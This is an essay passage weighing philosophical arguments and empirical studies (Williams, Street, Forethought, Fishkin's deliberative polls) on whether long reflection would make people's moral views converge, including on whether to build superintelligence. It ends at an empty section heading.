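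Nick Bostrom has speculated that philosophers have also made slow progress because the human brain may be unsuited to philosophy. In a passage that Forethought quotes from his 2014 book on superintelligence, he compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. On this view, they can barely do philosophy at all, and a better mind might settle questions they could not.

Parfit and Bostrom give different reasons for the same conclusion, that philosophers' failure to agree so far tells us little about whether they ever will. Disagreement among experts is evidence of a lasting division only if they have had a fair chance to resolve it. If they have lacked the time or ability, they might still agree. If either argument succeeds, it removes an objection to convergence but doesn't give us a reason to expect it.

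If philosophers are too inexperienced or too limited for their disagreements to mean much, their agreements mean less too, which weakens some of the evidence for convergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research that found clear majority positions among ethicists on several disputed practical questions. This is encouraging, but a majority at one time does not show that opinion is moving towards agreement, and philosophers may pick up views from their teachers and colleagues. Better evidence would be a steady narrowing of disagreement over several generations, among people trained in different traditions.

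The comparison with science is also imperfect. Scientists can test rival theories by experiment, and ethics has no obvious equivalent. Mathematicians reach agreement without experiments, but they do it by proving results from shared axioms. If ethics is more like mathematics, whether more time to reflect would bring agreement depends on how many moral premises people already share.

Bostrom's speculation is of limited use for deciding whether to build the first superintelligence, because people would have to build it before it could advise them. It is more relevant to what they should do afterwards. Even then, as Forethought points out, people with different starting points could each use a superintelligence to reflect in the way they preferred, and reach different answers.

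### Agreement on health, wealth and autonomy

People with very different outlooks already agree about a great deal. Nearly everyone thinks it is good for people to be healthy, to have enough money and to control their own lives. If people agree on this much after so little reflection, it seems reasonable to conclude that they share most of their basic values and that reflection would remove the few remaining differences.

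This argument is weakest where it infers shared basic values from agreement on these goods. Health, wealth and autonomy help people achieve almost any aim, so people with quite different aims will all want them, which is why the hedonist and the believer in preference satisfaction would both vote for the hospital. Forethought expects such agreement to fail as these goods become plentiful, because people would then turn to what they want for its own sake. It imagines two groups who each list the improvements they want in order of priority. Both lists begin with curing the easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty, and they may match for a long way down, but eventually the best future for one group rules out the best future for the other.

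Superintelligence could bring people to that point much sooner if, as its supporters hope, it made health and wealth plentiful. Two groups might sincerely agree to build it to cure disease, then disagree about what should come afterwards. If they foresaw this, they might also disagree beforehand about who should control it.

Some present agreement may also come from pressure. People with unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate, so they have reason to conform. Over time, conforming can change what they believe. Forethought's example is the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US federal government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Britain similarly pressed many countries to abolish slavery. The resulting agreement may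 be an improvement, but it does not show what each group would have concluded if left to reflect alone. Past moral progress is hard to use as evidence of convergence for the same reason. Ideal reflection would remove this pressure, so it could bring out disagreements that people now hide or have never thought through.

But people also agree about some things they do not value merely as means. Nearly all ethicists accept that pain is bad and that parents have a responsibility to care for their children. Exceptions include Mackie, who rejected all claims that anything is good or bad. Someone who thinks pain is bad usually thinks so even when it doesn't prevent the sufferer from doing anything else, and would still care about it with more money or better technology.

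This is the best part of the argument, and it might be enough to rule out a reckless superintelligence project. But it would not settle how to weigh a painful death against the loss of a much longer life, because people can agree that something matters and still disagree about how much.

### A shared human nature

Perhaps people agree about pain and children because, as members of one species, they have similar brains, needs and emotions, and similar reasons to live together. If similar minds reason about the same questions with the same information, they might reach similar conclusions, even without independent moral truths to guide them.

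Starting with similar values is not enough for people to converge, because reflection could either reduce or increase their differences. If each round of reflection shrinks the distance between two people's views by a tenth, about 0.5% of the original distance is left after fifty rounds. If each round instead increases the distance by a tenth, two people who started just as close end up about 117 times as far apart as they began. If reflection is more like a random walk, in which each step goes in an unpredictable direction, people who begin together will also tend to drift apart.

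Supporters of convergence therefore need a second premise, that human values have what mathematicians call a basin of attraction. A bowl is a basin of attraction for a marble, which rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside it. If human values have a broad basin, people could start with quite different views, make mistakes along the way, and still reach the same values.

The online essay *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* responds to an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about "corrigible" AI systems, which want to help their human overseers and accept correction from them. Christiano argued that such a system need not start with a perfect understanding of what its overseer wants, because it would want to improve that understanding and would build successors that understood better. The essay replies that the overseer's values may also be distorted. For example, people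 may give too much weight to a current ideology, admire those who are certain about morality, or refuse to hear arguments against their own beliefs. A corrigible system would correct its own mistakes about what these people want, but not the distortions in their values.

A reader of the essay guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. People may agree more easily on general principles of good thinking than on particular moral questions, and those with sound principles could use them to find their remaining mistakes. On this view, reflection might bring people together about cruelty, where many principles support the same conclusion, and drive them apart about whether it is good to create more happy people. Another reader doubted that the basin has a single lowest point. People's opinions and their society shape each other, so a series of steps that each seemed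 reasonable at the time could end in any of several stable outcomes. People could then all stay within the basin without coming to agree.

Human nature also includes traits that divide people who share them. Nearly everyone cares more about their own children than about a stranger's, so two parents can have the same feelings and each want the same lifeboat seat for their own child. Reflection that made each parent's love clearer and stronger would not settle whose child should have it. The eighty-year-old and the twenty-year-old are in a similar position. After superintelligence, this shared nature might not last. Forethought expects that some people would remain basically human while others enhanced their bodies or copied their minds into computers and altered the copies, so people would no longer begin reflecting from a shared nature.

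Forethought also thinks that shared human preferences are far too weak to make everyone choose the same ideal future, and compares such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack. But the choice about superintelligence has only a few options (build it now, later or never), so even weak shared preferences might lead most people to the same one.

Evidence that reflection brings moral views together would have to show people moving closer because they reflected. We could look for people who started far apart and ended close together after working through the arguments separately and in different orders. We could also use a one-sided argument to move people away from their views, then see whether they return after hearing the other side. Stronger evidence would come from communities with little contact that reached the same conclusion from opposite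 starting points. If similar people reflected carefully and ended further apart than they began, that would be evidence against convergence, at least on the question they considered.

Finding that all cultures share certain values is weaker evidence than it seems that reflection brings moral views together, because it mainly shows that people start close together. When everyone in a discussion group moves towards the same view, the cause may be the wish to fit in or one persuasive speaker, rather than the arguments. If the arguments caused the change, members should keep their new views after the group breaks up, and other groups that hear the same arguments should move in the same direction.

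## Weighing the arguments that reflection leaves moral views apart

People who reach the same moral view after long reflection might have found the truth, or they might only have become more alike. Bernard Williams and Sharon Street give different reasons for doubting that moral truth could lead people to agree. If they are right, convergence would need some other cause.

### Agreement in science and in ethics

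In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams contrasted agreement in ethics with agreement in science. Astronomers in different countries who measure the distance to the Moon get the same figure, and the best explanation is that the Moon is that far away. Williams thought agreement on general ethical questions, such as which acts are right, could not be explained this way. He allowed that people might all come to agree on these questions, but thought it would be a mistake to believe that moral facts had guided them there.

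This removes one reason to expect convergence but doesn't show that people won't converge. Trade, conquest or a shared human nature could still bring people to the same view, but they would have to do so on their own.

The contrast rests on what Williams called the "absolute conception" of the world, a description that any investigators could reach, however different from us. It would include mass and shape but not green, since creatures with other kinds of eyes might see no such property. We still know that grass is green, and learning how colour vision works doesn't make us doubt it, because the explanation shows that seeing colours is a reliable way of getting around the physical world.

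Moral words that both describe and judge, such as "chaste", are less secure. Members of a traditional society may agree about who is chaste and be right by their own standards. But if they ask why they use the word, they will learn that it helps them live in their society, and that people can live in other societies without it. They may then wonder whether theirs is a good way to live, which they cannot settle by studying how the word works. Some may stop using the word and lose the knowledge they expressed with it. Williams concluded that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. If so, it could end agreement within a society without producing a new one. It could also end some disagreements between societies, if the one that cared about chastity gave up the idea.

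Williams thought that the only intelligible way to make ethics objective would be to show that human nature makes one way of life best for human beings in general. He doubted that this would succeed. Every society restrains killing, injury and lying, but in very different ways. Aristotle's list of virtues differs from any we would write now, and the many kinds of human excellence don't all fit into one life. Williams allowed that a few vague beliefs would survive reflection, such as the belief that killing someone requires a special reason. But people who share that belief can still disagree about whether curing most diseases is reason enough to take a small risk of killing everyone.

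The philosopher Hilary Putnam examined these views in a lecture, *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*. He pointed out that physics can predict the path of a human body but cannot define supply and demand or explain how they are related. Economics still has laws. A realist can use this point to argue that ethics may contain truths even though moral words would never appear in a description of the world that aliens could share.

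Putnam's point shows that a subject can have something to discover without being part of physics. But economists can check a claim about prices against what buyers do, and realists need a similar check on moral views. Mathematics manages without one, but Williams thought it was also a poor model for ethics, because any consistent piece of mathematics can be accepted alongside the rest, while consistent moral outlooks can conflict. Mathematicians can accept two geometries with different axioms, but a society can't follow both a rule that permits building superintelligence and a rule that forbids it.

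Williams also thought that a moral theory could not explain people's mistakes the way a theory of perception can. Enoch attempts such an explanation when he suggests that self-interest distorts moral judgment. If someone developed it far enough to predict who would make which moral mistakes, the contrast Williams draws would be less sharp. Until then, Williams has the better case on general moral questions, though he argues only against agreement caused by truth and does not rule out agreement from other causes.

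### Where moral starting points come from

People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that natural selection largely explains this, because ancestors with such tendencies left more descendants. Selection acted indirectly, by shaping basic urges like those of other animals, such as a chimpanzee's readiness to help another that has groomed it. These urges then shaped the judgments people make when they think.

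Different urges would have led to different judgments. If humans had evolved more like lions, men would often feel called on to kill other men's children, and the mothers would not hold it against them. If humans had evolved more like social insects, they might value their own survival only when it helped the community. Street presumes that our considered moral views would then have been very different too.

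Sharon Street argues that moral realists face a dilemma, because they must say whether the evolutionary forces that shaped our values are related to the independent truths they believe in. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. We might arrive, but only by luck, so most of our moral judgments are probably wrong.

A realist who thinks evolution led us towards moral truth has to explain how. The obvious proposal, which Street calls the tracking account, is that ancestors who could recognize moral truths survived better. Street thinks it is simpler and clearer to say that moral judgments helped our ancestors survive by making them act in useful ways, and that this tells us more about why people hold these particular values. Feeling that one ought to return a favour led to cooperation, much as a reflex pulls a hand off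 a hot surface, and cooperation helped people survive whether or not there was any truth about what they ought to do.

Realists might hope that reflection could correct evolution's distortion of our values. Street replies that when we reflect on values, we can only test some of our judgments against others, so if evolution distorted all of them, the judgments we test with are distorted too.

She also considers the suggestion that moral insight, like the ability to do astrophysics, is a by-product of some other ability. She thinks such a specialized ability is about as unlikely to have arisen by accident as the human eye. If it grew out of a simpler ability to detect moral truths, the realist must explain how that simpler ability evolved.

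Realists have replied to both sides of the dilemma. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the tracking account against its three main objections. *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune 2011) argues that realists have a tenable answer whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If this claim is true, evolution could have led us to many correct judgments without our detecting any moral truths, by making helpful things pleasant and teaching us to value them. If it is false, many of our judgments are wrong and the sceptical conclusion is correct. Either way, evolution gives realists no new reason to worry about what they can know.

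Skarsaune's reply shows that realism could survive Street's argument, but it does not help people find the truth if they don't already have it. Someone who doubts that pleasure is good would need some other reason to believe that it is.

Street's argument also gives less reason to expect humans to diverge from one another than it seems to. It suggests that thoughtful lions and thoughtful humans would end up with very different values, but all humans share an evolutionary history, which helps explain why they start with similar values. Street thinks that differences in people's considered judgments come mostly from influences such as culture and upbringing. But her point about tools applies to these differences too, because people who can test their values only against their other values may never correct what their culture taught them, unless the tendencies all humans share are strong enough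 to correct it.

### The dilemma from realism and anti-realism

Williams and Street both argue against realism, but convergence could be unlikely even if realism is true. In an essay for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a demanding kind of convergence, in which most people with power understand what is good and pursue it. They argue that this is unlikely whether or not realism is true.

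The authors agree that realism makes shared belief more likely. But if the moral truth seemed alien, whether people followed it would depend partly on how moral belief relates to motivation. Internalists think that anyone who believes stealing is wrong must be at least somewhat averse to stealing, while externalists think a person could believe it and not care. If internalism is true, people may avoid learning truths that would make them act against their own interests, and if externalism is true, they may learn those truths and carry on as before.

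The essay gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. They might suspect that after countless years of reflection, they would see no justification for caring more about their partner than about anyone else. Few people would change their plans because of what this distant version of themselves would think.

This part of the dilemma is weaker against idealized reflection than against the conditions it was meant for. People with full information cannot avoid learning the truth, so if internalism is right, they would be motivated to follow it. Actual people could still refuse to do what their idealized selves recommended. The argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that people would act on a consensus than to doubt that they would reach one.

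It also assumes that moral truth is far from what people now believe. If the tracking account is right, people's most confident judgments may be roughly correct, and the truth may not seem very strange to them. If the truth is very strange, Street's question applies again, because it is unclear how people who test each judgment only against their other judgments would find it.

Suppose instead that anti-realism is true. On its simplest version, one outcome is better than another for a person if that person prefers it. People's preferences then conflict even when they have the same form, as with the two parents who each want the lifeboat seat for their own child. On a more careful version, one outcome is better for a person if they would prefer it after ideal reflection. People would converge if there were one correct way to reflect, but the paper argues that this fits badly with the doubts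 about objective correctness that lead people to anti-realism. Otherwise each person reflects in their own way and makes their own choices about procedure.

Even if people reflected by the same procedure, many moral questions would stay open. People would have to settle what wellbeing is, and whether anything else matters for its own sake, such as nature or beauty. They would also have to decide how much of one good makes up for losing some of another, and whether twice as much of a good thing is twice as valuable or, if less, how quickly its value tails off. The authors call these questions "free parameters", after the values that a mathematical model's equations leave open. They see no reason why people who start with different intuitions would answer them all the same way.

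The disagreement between the two classical utilitarians about the nature of pleasure shows how hard this could be. Derek Parfit wrote that the pleasures of quenching a great thirst, listening to music, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If he was right, the two utilitarians have no single quality to maximize.

The more open questions there are, the less likely two people are to agree on all of them, even if they are likely to agree on each one. If two people have an 80% chance of agreeing on each of ten questions, and the answers are independent, they have only about an 11% chance of agreeing on all ten. With a 95% chance on each question, the chance of complete agreement is still only about 60%. Real answers are probably not independent, since someone's view of wellbeing affects their other views, so these figures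 probably understate the chance of complete agreement.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a collection that includes the essay, considers several replies in its footnotes. One is that all people are drawn to some experiences and repelled by others, which could give even anti-realists a shared target. *Better Futures* answers that many people value things that repel others, such as intense exercise and sad films, while addicts may crave experiences they don't value.

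Another reply is that after reflection, people might want each other's wishes to be fulfilled. The authors think that long reflection could change everyone so much that this hope is like a six-year-old's confidence that a classmate will be their best friend forever. The comparison is fair if people reflect for millions of years and remake themselves, but less convincing if they remain recognizably human.

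The essay also describes an easygoing person who is content if friends and family live good lives and the rest of the future is not terrible. Such a person could accept many different futures. According to the essay, its readers probably don't think this way, but most people with a stake in superintelligence will never read it. If many of them are easygoing, they could agree on a decision without sharing the same values or agreeing on what is best.

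The anti-realist side of the dilemma is convincing against the strong version of the claim, that all humans would agree on what kind of future to build. If only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible, as the argument assumes, even a small difference in values could make one person's ideal future nearly worthless to another. The modest version requires only that people reach the same answer about building superintelligence, and many of the questions that reflection leaves open don't affect that answer. Two people can disagree about whether music or mathematics gives the better pleasure and still agree to wait ten years. They are less likely to agree on when to build if they disagree about how much extra life for people now alive would justify a given risk of extinction.

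### Reflection as a random walk

Forethought compares reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after walking ten metres in any direction, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Forethought suggests that people may agree as much as they do because they have reflected so little.

A simple model shows how the outcome of reflection depends on whether anything pulls people's views together. It is only an illustration, since nobody knows how to measure the distance between two moral views or what counts as one step of reflection. Two people start at the same point, and at each step each moves one unit in a random direction, independently of the other. The typical gap between them is the square root of the average squared gap over many runs.

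Each person's step adds 1 to the average squared gap, so together they add 2. After 100 steps the average squared gap is 200, so the typical gap is the square root of 200, or about 14. The typical gap keeps growing as long as they walk.

Now suppose something pulls both people towards the same point, moving them 10% of the way there before each random step. This multiplies the gap by 0.9 and its square by 0.81, and the random steps still add 2. The average squared gap S stops growing when S = 0.81S + 2, which makes S about 10.5 and the typical gap about 3.2. If each person is instead pulled towards a separate point, and the two points are 20 units apart, the gap settles at about 20.

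| Typical gap between two people who start together | After 4 steps | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 2.8 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 10% pull towards the same point | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10% pull towards points 20 units apart | 7.3 | 18.8 | 20.3 |

After four steps, people whose views wander with no pull and people pulled toward a shared point are about equally close to each other. If humanity has taken only a few steps, we can infer very little from its present agreement about which of these two cases we are in. After 100 steps, two people pulled toward separate points are further apart than two who wander aimlessly, because each moves steadily toward a view that suits them and not the other.

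Starting points matter less when people are pulled towards the same point. If two people begin 20 units apart and nothing pulls them, the typical gap after 100 steps is about 24. With a 10% pull towards a shared point, the gap is about 3.2, the same as if they had started together.

The assumption that people's steps are independent is unrealistic, since people who reflect together hear many of the same arguments. If their steps have a correlation of 0.5, the typical gap with no pull is 10 after 100 steps instead of 14, and it still grows without limit, but more slowly. Shared arguments would stop this growth only if they moved everyone in exactly the same way or also pulled people towards one view.

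### What could pull people together

The dispute about convergence is therefore largely about whether reflection would lead people to the same moral views even if they start from different ones.

Forethought doubts the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. It thinks shared human preferences are too weak to produce convergence, and concludes that any strong enough influence would have to come from the world itself. The arguments for the correct moral view might be much better than those for any other, or a good experience might, by its nature, incline whoever has it to believe that it is good. Either influence would affect aliens as well as humans.

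Williams's argument counts against an attractor of this kind, and Street's account of evolution suggests a weaker one that only humans share. Its strength matters because, in the model, the gap levels off at about 10 units with a pull of 1%, compared with about 3 units with a pull of 10%. A gap of 10 units would be too wide for people to agree on the single best future, but it might be small enough for them to agree on whether to build superintelligence now, later or never.

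### Realism without convergence

Moral realists need not claim that informed and rational people would agree, as Sarah McGrath argues in *Moral Realism without Convergence* (2010). Realists hold that moral truths are "stance-independent", in Russ Shafer-Landau's term. In Street's example, it would remain true that Hitler was morally depraved even if everyone, including Hitler, denied it after reflection. Reflection is therefore not guaranteed to lead people to the truth.

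Other realists accept that some kinds of moral disagreement would count against their view, but argue that the disagreements we observe are harmless to it, for example because the people involved share the same moral values or did not form their views by reflective equilibrium. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a University of Notre Dame dissertation, calls these realists "convergentists". It replies that people do not agree on moral values, and that reflective equilibrium probably would not make them agree. Even if it did under ideal conditions, this would not show that people can use it to find moral truths now.

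The dissertation also discusses the philosopher Brian Leiter's argument that philosophers' disagreement about reasons for action is best explained by there being no objective reasons. The dissertation suggests instead that the philosophers have different evidence. If they could pool it, as scientists do, there would be some hope of agreement. But if someone's evidence includes how a case strikes them, describing that impression to others doesn't give them the same evidence, so full information might not remove the difference.

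If moral realists give up the claim that reflection would make moral views converge, they avoid the argument that moral truths would have produced more agreement, but they have a harder time explaining moral knowledge. If someone who knows just as much and reasons just as well disagrees with us, we need some reason to think we are the ones who are right.

If these arguments are right, realists also lose the hope that reflection would produce a consensus. Suppose one person believes it would be wrong to build superintelligence at a 1% risk of extinction, another believes it would be wrong not to, and both have reflected under ideal conditions. A realist can say at least one of them is mistaken. But a mistaken person would have no factual error or lapse of reasoning to correct, and would experience a decision based on the moral truth as the other side getting its way. The two would need a vote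 or a bargain just as much as two anti-realists would.

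## Testing whether reflection and deliberation bring people together

Two people who had both reflected perfectly might still disagree and need a vote. Nobody can observe ideal reflection, but experiments can help show how often this would happen. Psychologists can press people to defend a moral view, give them time to think or teach them ethics, and political scientists can bring strangers together to argue for a weekend. Researchers can then check whether people's views ended up closer together, further apart or about where they began.

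### Thinking alone

In 2000 the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 university students about stories that most people find offensive but in which nobody is harmed. In the best known, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, tell no one and decide not to do it again. Most of the students condemned them. The interviewer countered each reason the students gave, for example by pointing out the contraception to anyone who worried about pregnancy. Many students ran out of reasons and admitted it, but still condemned the pair. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and concluded that people mostly make moral judgments by intuition and look for arguments afterwards.

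If moral judgment generally works this way, more time and better arguments would leave most disagreements as they are. But the study was small and never appeared in a journal. In 2015 Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman offered a simpler explanation, that many people do not believe the story. Their participants doubted that siblings could do this without hurting themselves or their family, whatever the story said, and some thought that breaking a basic social rule was reason enough to condemn the act. Once the researchers allowed for these reasons, hardly anyone was dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues have since reproduced dumbfounding in interviews and computer tasks. They reply that people who cite a principle such as avoiding harm often can't state it unprompted or don't apply it to other cases, so the principle may be a justification they found after making their judgment.

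The dispute matters for any attempt to find out what people would think if they agreed on the facts. Someone asked to suppose that a superintelligence is safe may still doubt it, as Royzman's participants doubted that Julie and Mark would be fine. If she then opposes building it, she will seem to have a moral objection when she actually doubts that it is safe.

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene used the same story in 2012 to test whether thinking makes people more responsive to good arguments. Participants read one of two arguments for tolerating Julie and Mark. The strong one was that our disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, so it is a poor guide when no child can result. The weak one was that the couple's act was acceptable because it added to the love in the world. Participants who had to answer at once responded to the two arguments in much the same way,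 but those who had to wait two minutes were more tolerant after the strong one.

Supporters of convergence would hope to see this result, since arguments can bring people together only if better ones persuade more than worse ones. But the samples were small, and two minutes of thought about one story is not much evidence about moral reasoning. In 2019 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys had people answer dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, first in a hurry while also remembering a pattern, and then with plenty of time. People usually kept their first answer, and most of those who finally chose the sacrifice had already chosen it in a hurry.

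People may also use their reasoning to defend their own side. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this on 1,111 American adults in a study published in 2017. Some participants saw results from a trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Many people notice the 223 and conclude that the cream works, but only 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the other patients. As expected, participants who were good with numbers interpreted the results correctly more often.

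Other participants saw the same kind of figures presented as crime statistics from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. Numerical skill helped these participants mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more about what the same figures showed than the least numerate ones did. If this pattern held generally, training everyone to reason better could increase disagreement, at least on questions that divide political camps.

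The result has not held up well. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand looked for the same pattern in a large random sample of Americans in 2023 and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with about 10,000 people and almost never found that correcting a partisan's mistake made him believe it more strongly. These findings remove a reason to think that people would polarize over facts no matter how well they reasoned.

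### What ethics teaching changes

Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The meat group read a philosopher's argument for vegetarianism and discussed it for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. Among the students whose campus purchase records were available, meat fell from 52% to 45% of purchases in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

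The same researchers repeated the lesson with 730 students in a study published in 2023, this time without a charity group. Agreement rose from 37% before the class to 54% a few days after it. So an argument can shift moral opinion and even behaviour, and it did so twice. But the students did not come closer together, because the lesson moved opinion away from a majority view and towards an even split. In the first study, the chance that two randomly chosen students disagreed with each other about the statement was 2 × 0.29 × 0.71, or about 41%, in the charity group and 2 × 0.43 × 0.57, or about 49%, in the meat group.

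We would need many more lessons to know whether opinion would reach a new consensus at 90% or stop at half. The students also heard mainly one side, and their opinions might have partly shifted back if they had then read the best defence of meat-eating.

Professional ethicists have heard both sides for years. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that 60% of ethicists thought regularly eating mammal meat was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Training in ethics may have changed their opinions, or people who already held them may be more likely to become ethicists. But the ethicists were no less likely than other philosophers to have eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal. A consensus on superintelligence among people who had studied it might have just as little effect on their behavior.

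### Philosophers and the order of cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006) collects evidence that irrelevant details affect philosophers' moral judgments no less than other people's. Several teams have found that people judge moral cases differently depending on which case they see first. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether this effect is smaller or absent among professional philosophers. Philosophers showed it too, even though they already knew the cases well, and on some cases the order affected their answers but not other people's. If training corrected the mistakes that divide people, we would expect philosophers to be less affected.

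The cases included versions of the two that Ana considered, diverting a trolley at a switch and pushing a man off a footbridge. People who see the footbridge case first tend, like Ana, to judge the switch case more harshly, and so treat the two more alike. In a later study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told some of the philosophers to think carefully before answering and to consider how they would react if the case were worded differently. This didn't reduce the effect of order, which also persisted among specialists in ethics.

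Wording can change people's judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told participants that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted. Most preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they told another group that the first programme would let 400 people die, most chose the gamble, although the outcomes were the same. Arguments about superintelligence can be worded either way, since a supporter can count the people who will die of disease during each year of delay, and an opponent can count the people an early launch would put at risk.

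Some reported influences of this kind aren't real. The encyclopedia's list includes bad smells and the use of soap, but when David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated the work on cleanliness in 2014 with much larger samples, they found no effect. The much stronger evidence on order and wording shows that reflection as philosophers now practise it doesn't remove path dependence, though much longer reflection might.

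Philosophers' settled opinions, as opposed to their reactions to single cases, give a more mixed picture. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020 and received 1,785 replies. On normative ethics, the theory of what makes acts right, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character; 32% towards deontology, which starts from duties and rights; and 31% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some respondents chose more than one. These figures don't suggest that philosophers are close to agreeing on basic values.

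The same people agreed much more on several practical questions. About 75% thought capital punishment impermissible, and about 82% thought abortion permissible in an ordinary case in the first three months of pregnancy. They seem to have converged on which acts are permissible without converging on the values that explain why, which is all that the modest version of the claim requires. But philosophers may lean the same way politically for reasons that have little to do with their arguments, and if so, reflection explains less of their agreement than it seems to.

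There were no such majorities on the practical questions most relevant to superintelligence. Asked whether they would choose immortality, 45% said yes and 41% no. No position won a majority in population ethics, which concerns how to compare futures that contain different people or different numbers of people. Those who hold a person-affecting view count only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Those who hold an impersonal view also count the good lives of possible future people, so they consider human extinction a far greater loss. Someone deciding how much risk of extinction to accept for the sake of longer lives needs an answer to both questions, and the people who have thought about them longest are divided on both.

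### Talking with people who agree and people who don't

Discussion can push people apart if they talk mainly to those who already agree with them. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered about sixty people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, in Colorado. They put them in ten small groups, each from a single city, to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The participants recorded their opinions privately before and after. Opinions within each group became more alike, but the gap between the cities widened, because the Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative.

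Sunstein calls this the law of group polarization, and many experiments since the 1960s have shown the same effect. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the two causes he gives. A group that leans one way hears more arguments for that side, and its members adjust their opinions to be in good standing with the others. Neither is a feature of ideal reflection, so the Colorado result is a warning about the makeup of the group and gives little evidence about where reflection leads.

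James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed Deliberative Polling to counter both causes. Organizers recruit a random sample, give everyone briefing papers checked by advisers from opposing sides, and randomly assign people to small groups. Trained moderators make sure each group considers the arguments on both sides. Participants question panels of experts who disagree, and give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire, without voting or trying to reach a group decision.

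In September 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues tested whether this brings opponents together at America in One Room, an event held over a long weekend in Dallas. There, 526 registered voters from around the United States discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), and a control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending. On 26 of the proposals, Republicans and Democrats began sharply opposed, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale.

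By the end of the weekend, the average Republican and the average Democrat had moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as statistically significant. The control group hardly changed. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and support among Democrats for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had divided them less sharply.

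People who began at 0 or 10 moved inwards on all 26 proposals. Some of this movement would be expected even without deliberation, because someone at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, and people who happen to give an extreme answer one day often give a milder one the next. But the same effects should have appeared in the control group, and the participants' shifts were still significant by comparison.

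Republicans and Democrats can also move closer by splitting the difference. If each group of 13 simply drifted towards its own average, the two parties would approach each other even if no argument had persuaded anyone, but they should move in opposite directions. In the averages that Fishkin and colleagues report, the parties moved in the same direction on 19 of the 26 proposals, although some of the shifts were tiny. On seven of those, both shifts were statistically significant, so something in the weekend other than compromise moved both parties the same way. Support for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, rose from 4.2 to 6.2 among Republicans and from 7.2 to 8.6 among Democrats.

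Participants may have changed their opinions because of the better argument, or because of something less encouraging, such as an unintended slant in the briefing papers or the influence of the other people in the room. The moderators probably weren't the cause, since more than 90% of participants strongly denied that theirs had tried to influence the group. In earlier deliberative polls that separated the effects of information and discussion, people who only received the information changed their opinions little or not at all. So discussion seems to cause much of the change, which counts against the idea that disagreement comes mainly from lack of information. Perhaps people need others to make them take the other side's facts seriously. But discussion also exposes them to pressure, and the confidential questionnaire only partly protects them from it.

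*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) averaged each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into one score from liberal to conservative. The participants' scores moved a good deal over the weekend. By July 2020, ten months later, they had moved much of the way back, and the remaining change disappeared when compared with the control group.

The weekend did affect how people voted. In October 2020 the participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by about 28 percentage points, while the control group favoured him by about 4. The researchers attribute this to a "civic awakening", meaning that participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and had more confidence in their own opinions. In *Deliberation can save democracy*, published in Persuasion, the organizers report that the parties also moved closer at later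 events on climate change and democratic reform, and that the climate event also affected voting a year later.

Fishkin and his colleagues do not think the reversion undermines their method, because a public consultation is meant to show what people think while the arguments are fresh. It is a more serious problem for predicting where a long reflection would end, because the polls can't show why participants went back to their old opinions. They may have forgotten the arguments or heard only one side at home, in which case their views would presumably have stayed close if they had kept all the information. Or their opinions in Dallas may have been partly a way of getting on with the group, in which case the agreement was never their considered view.

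### Agreement through a machine

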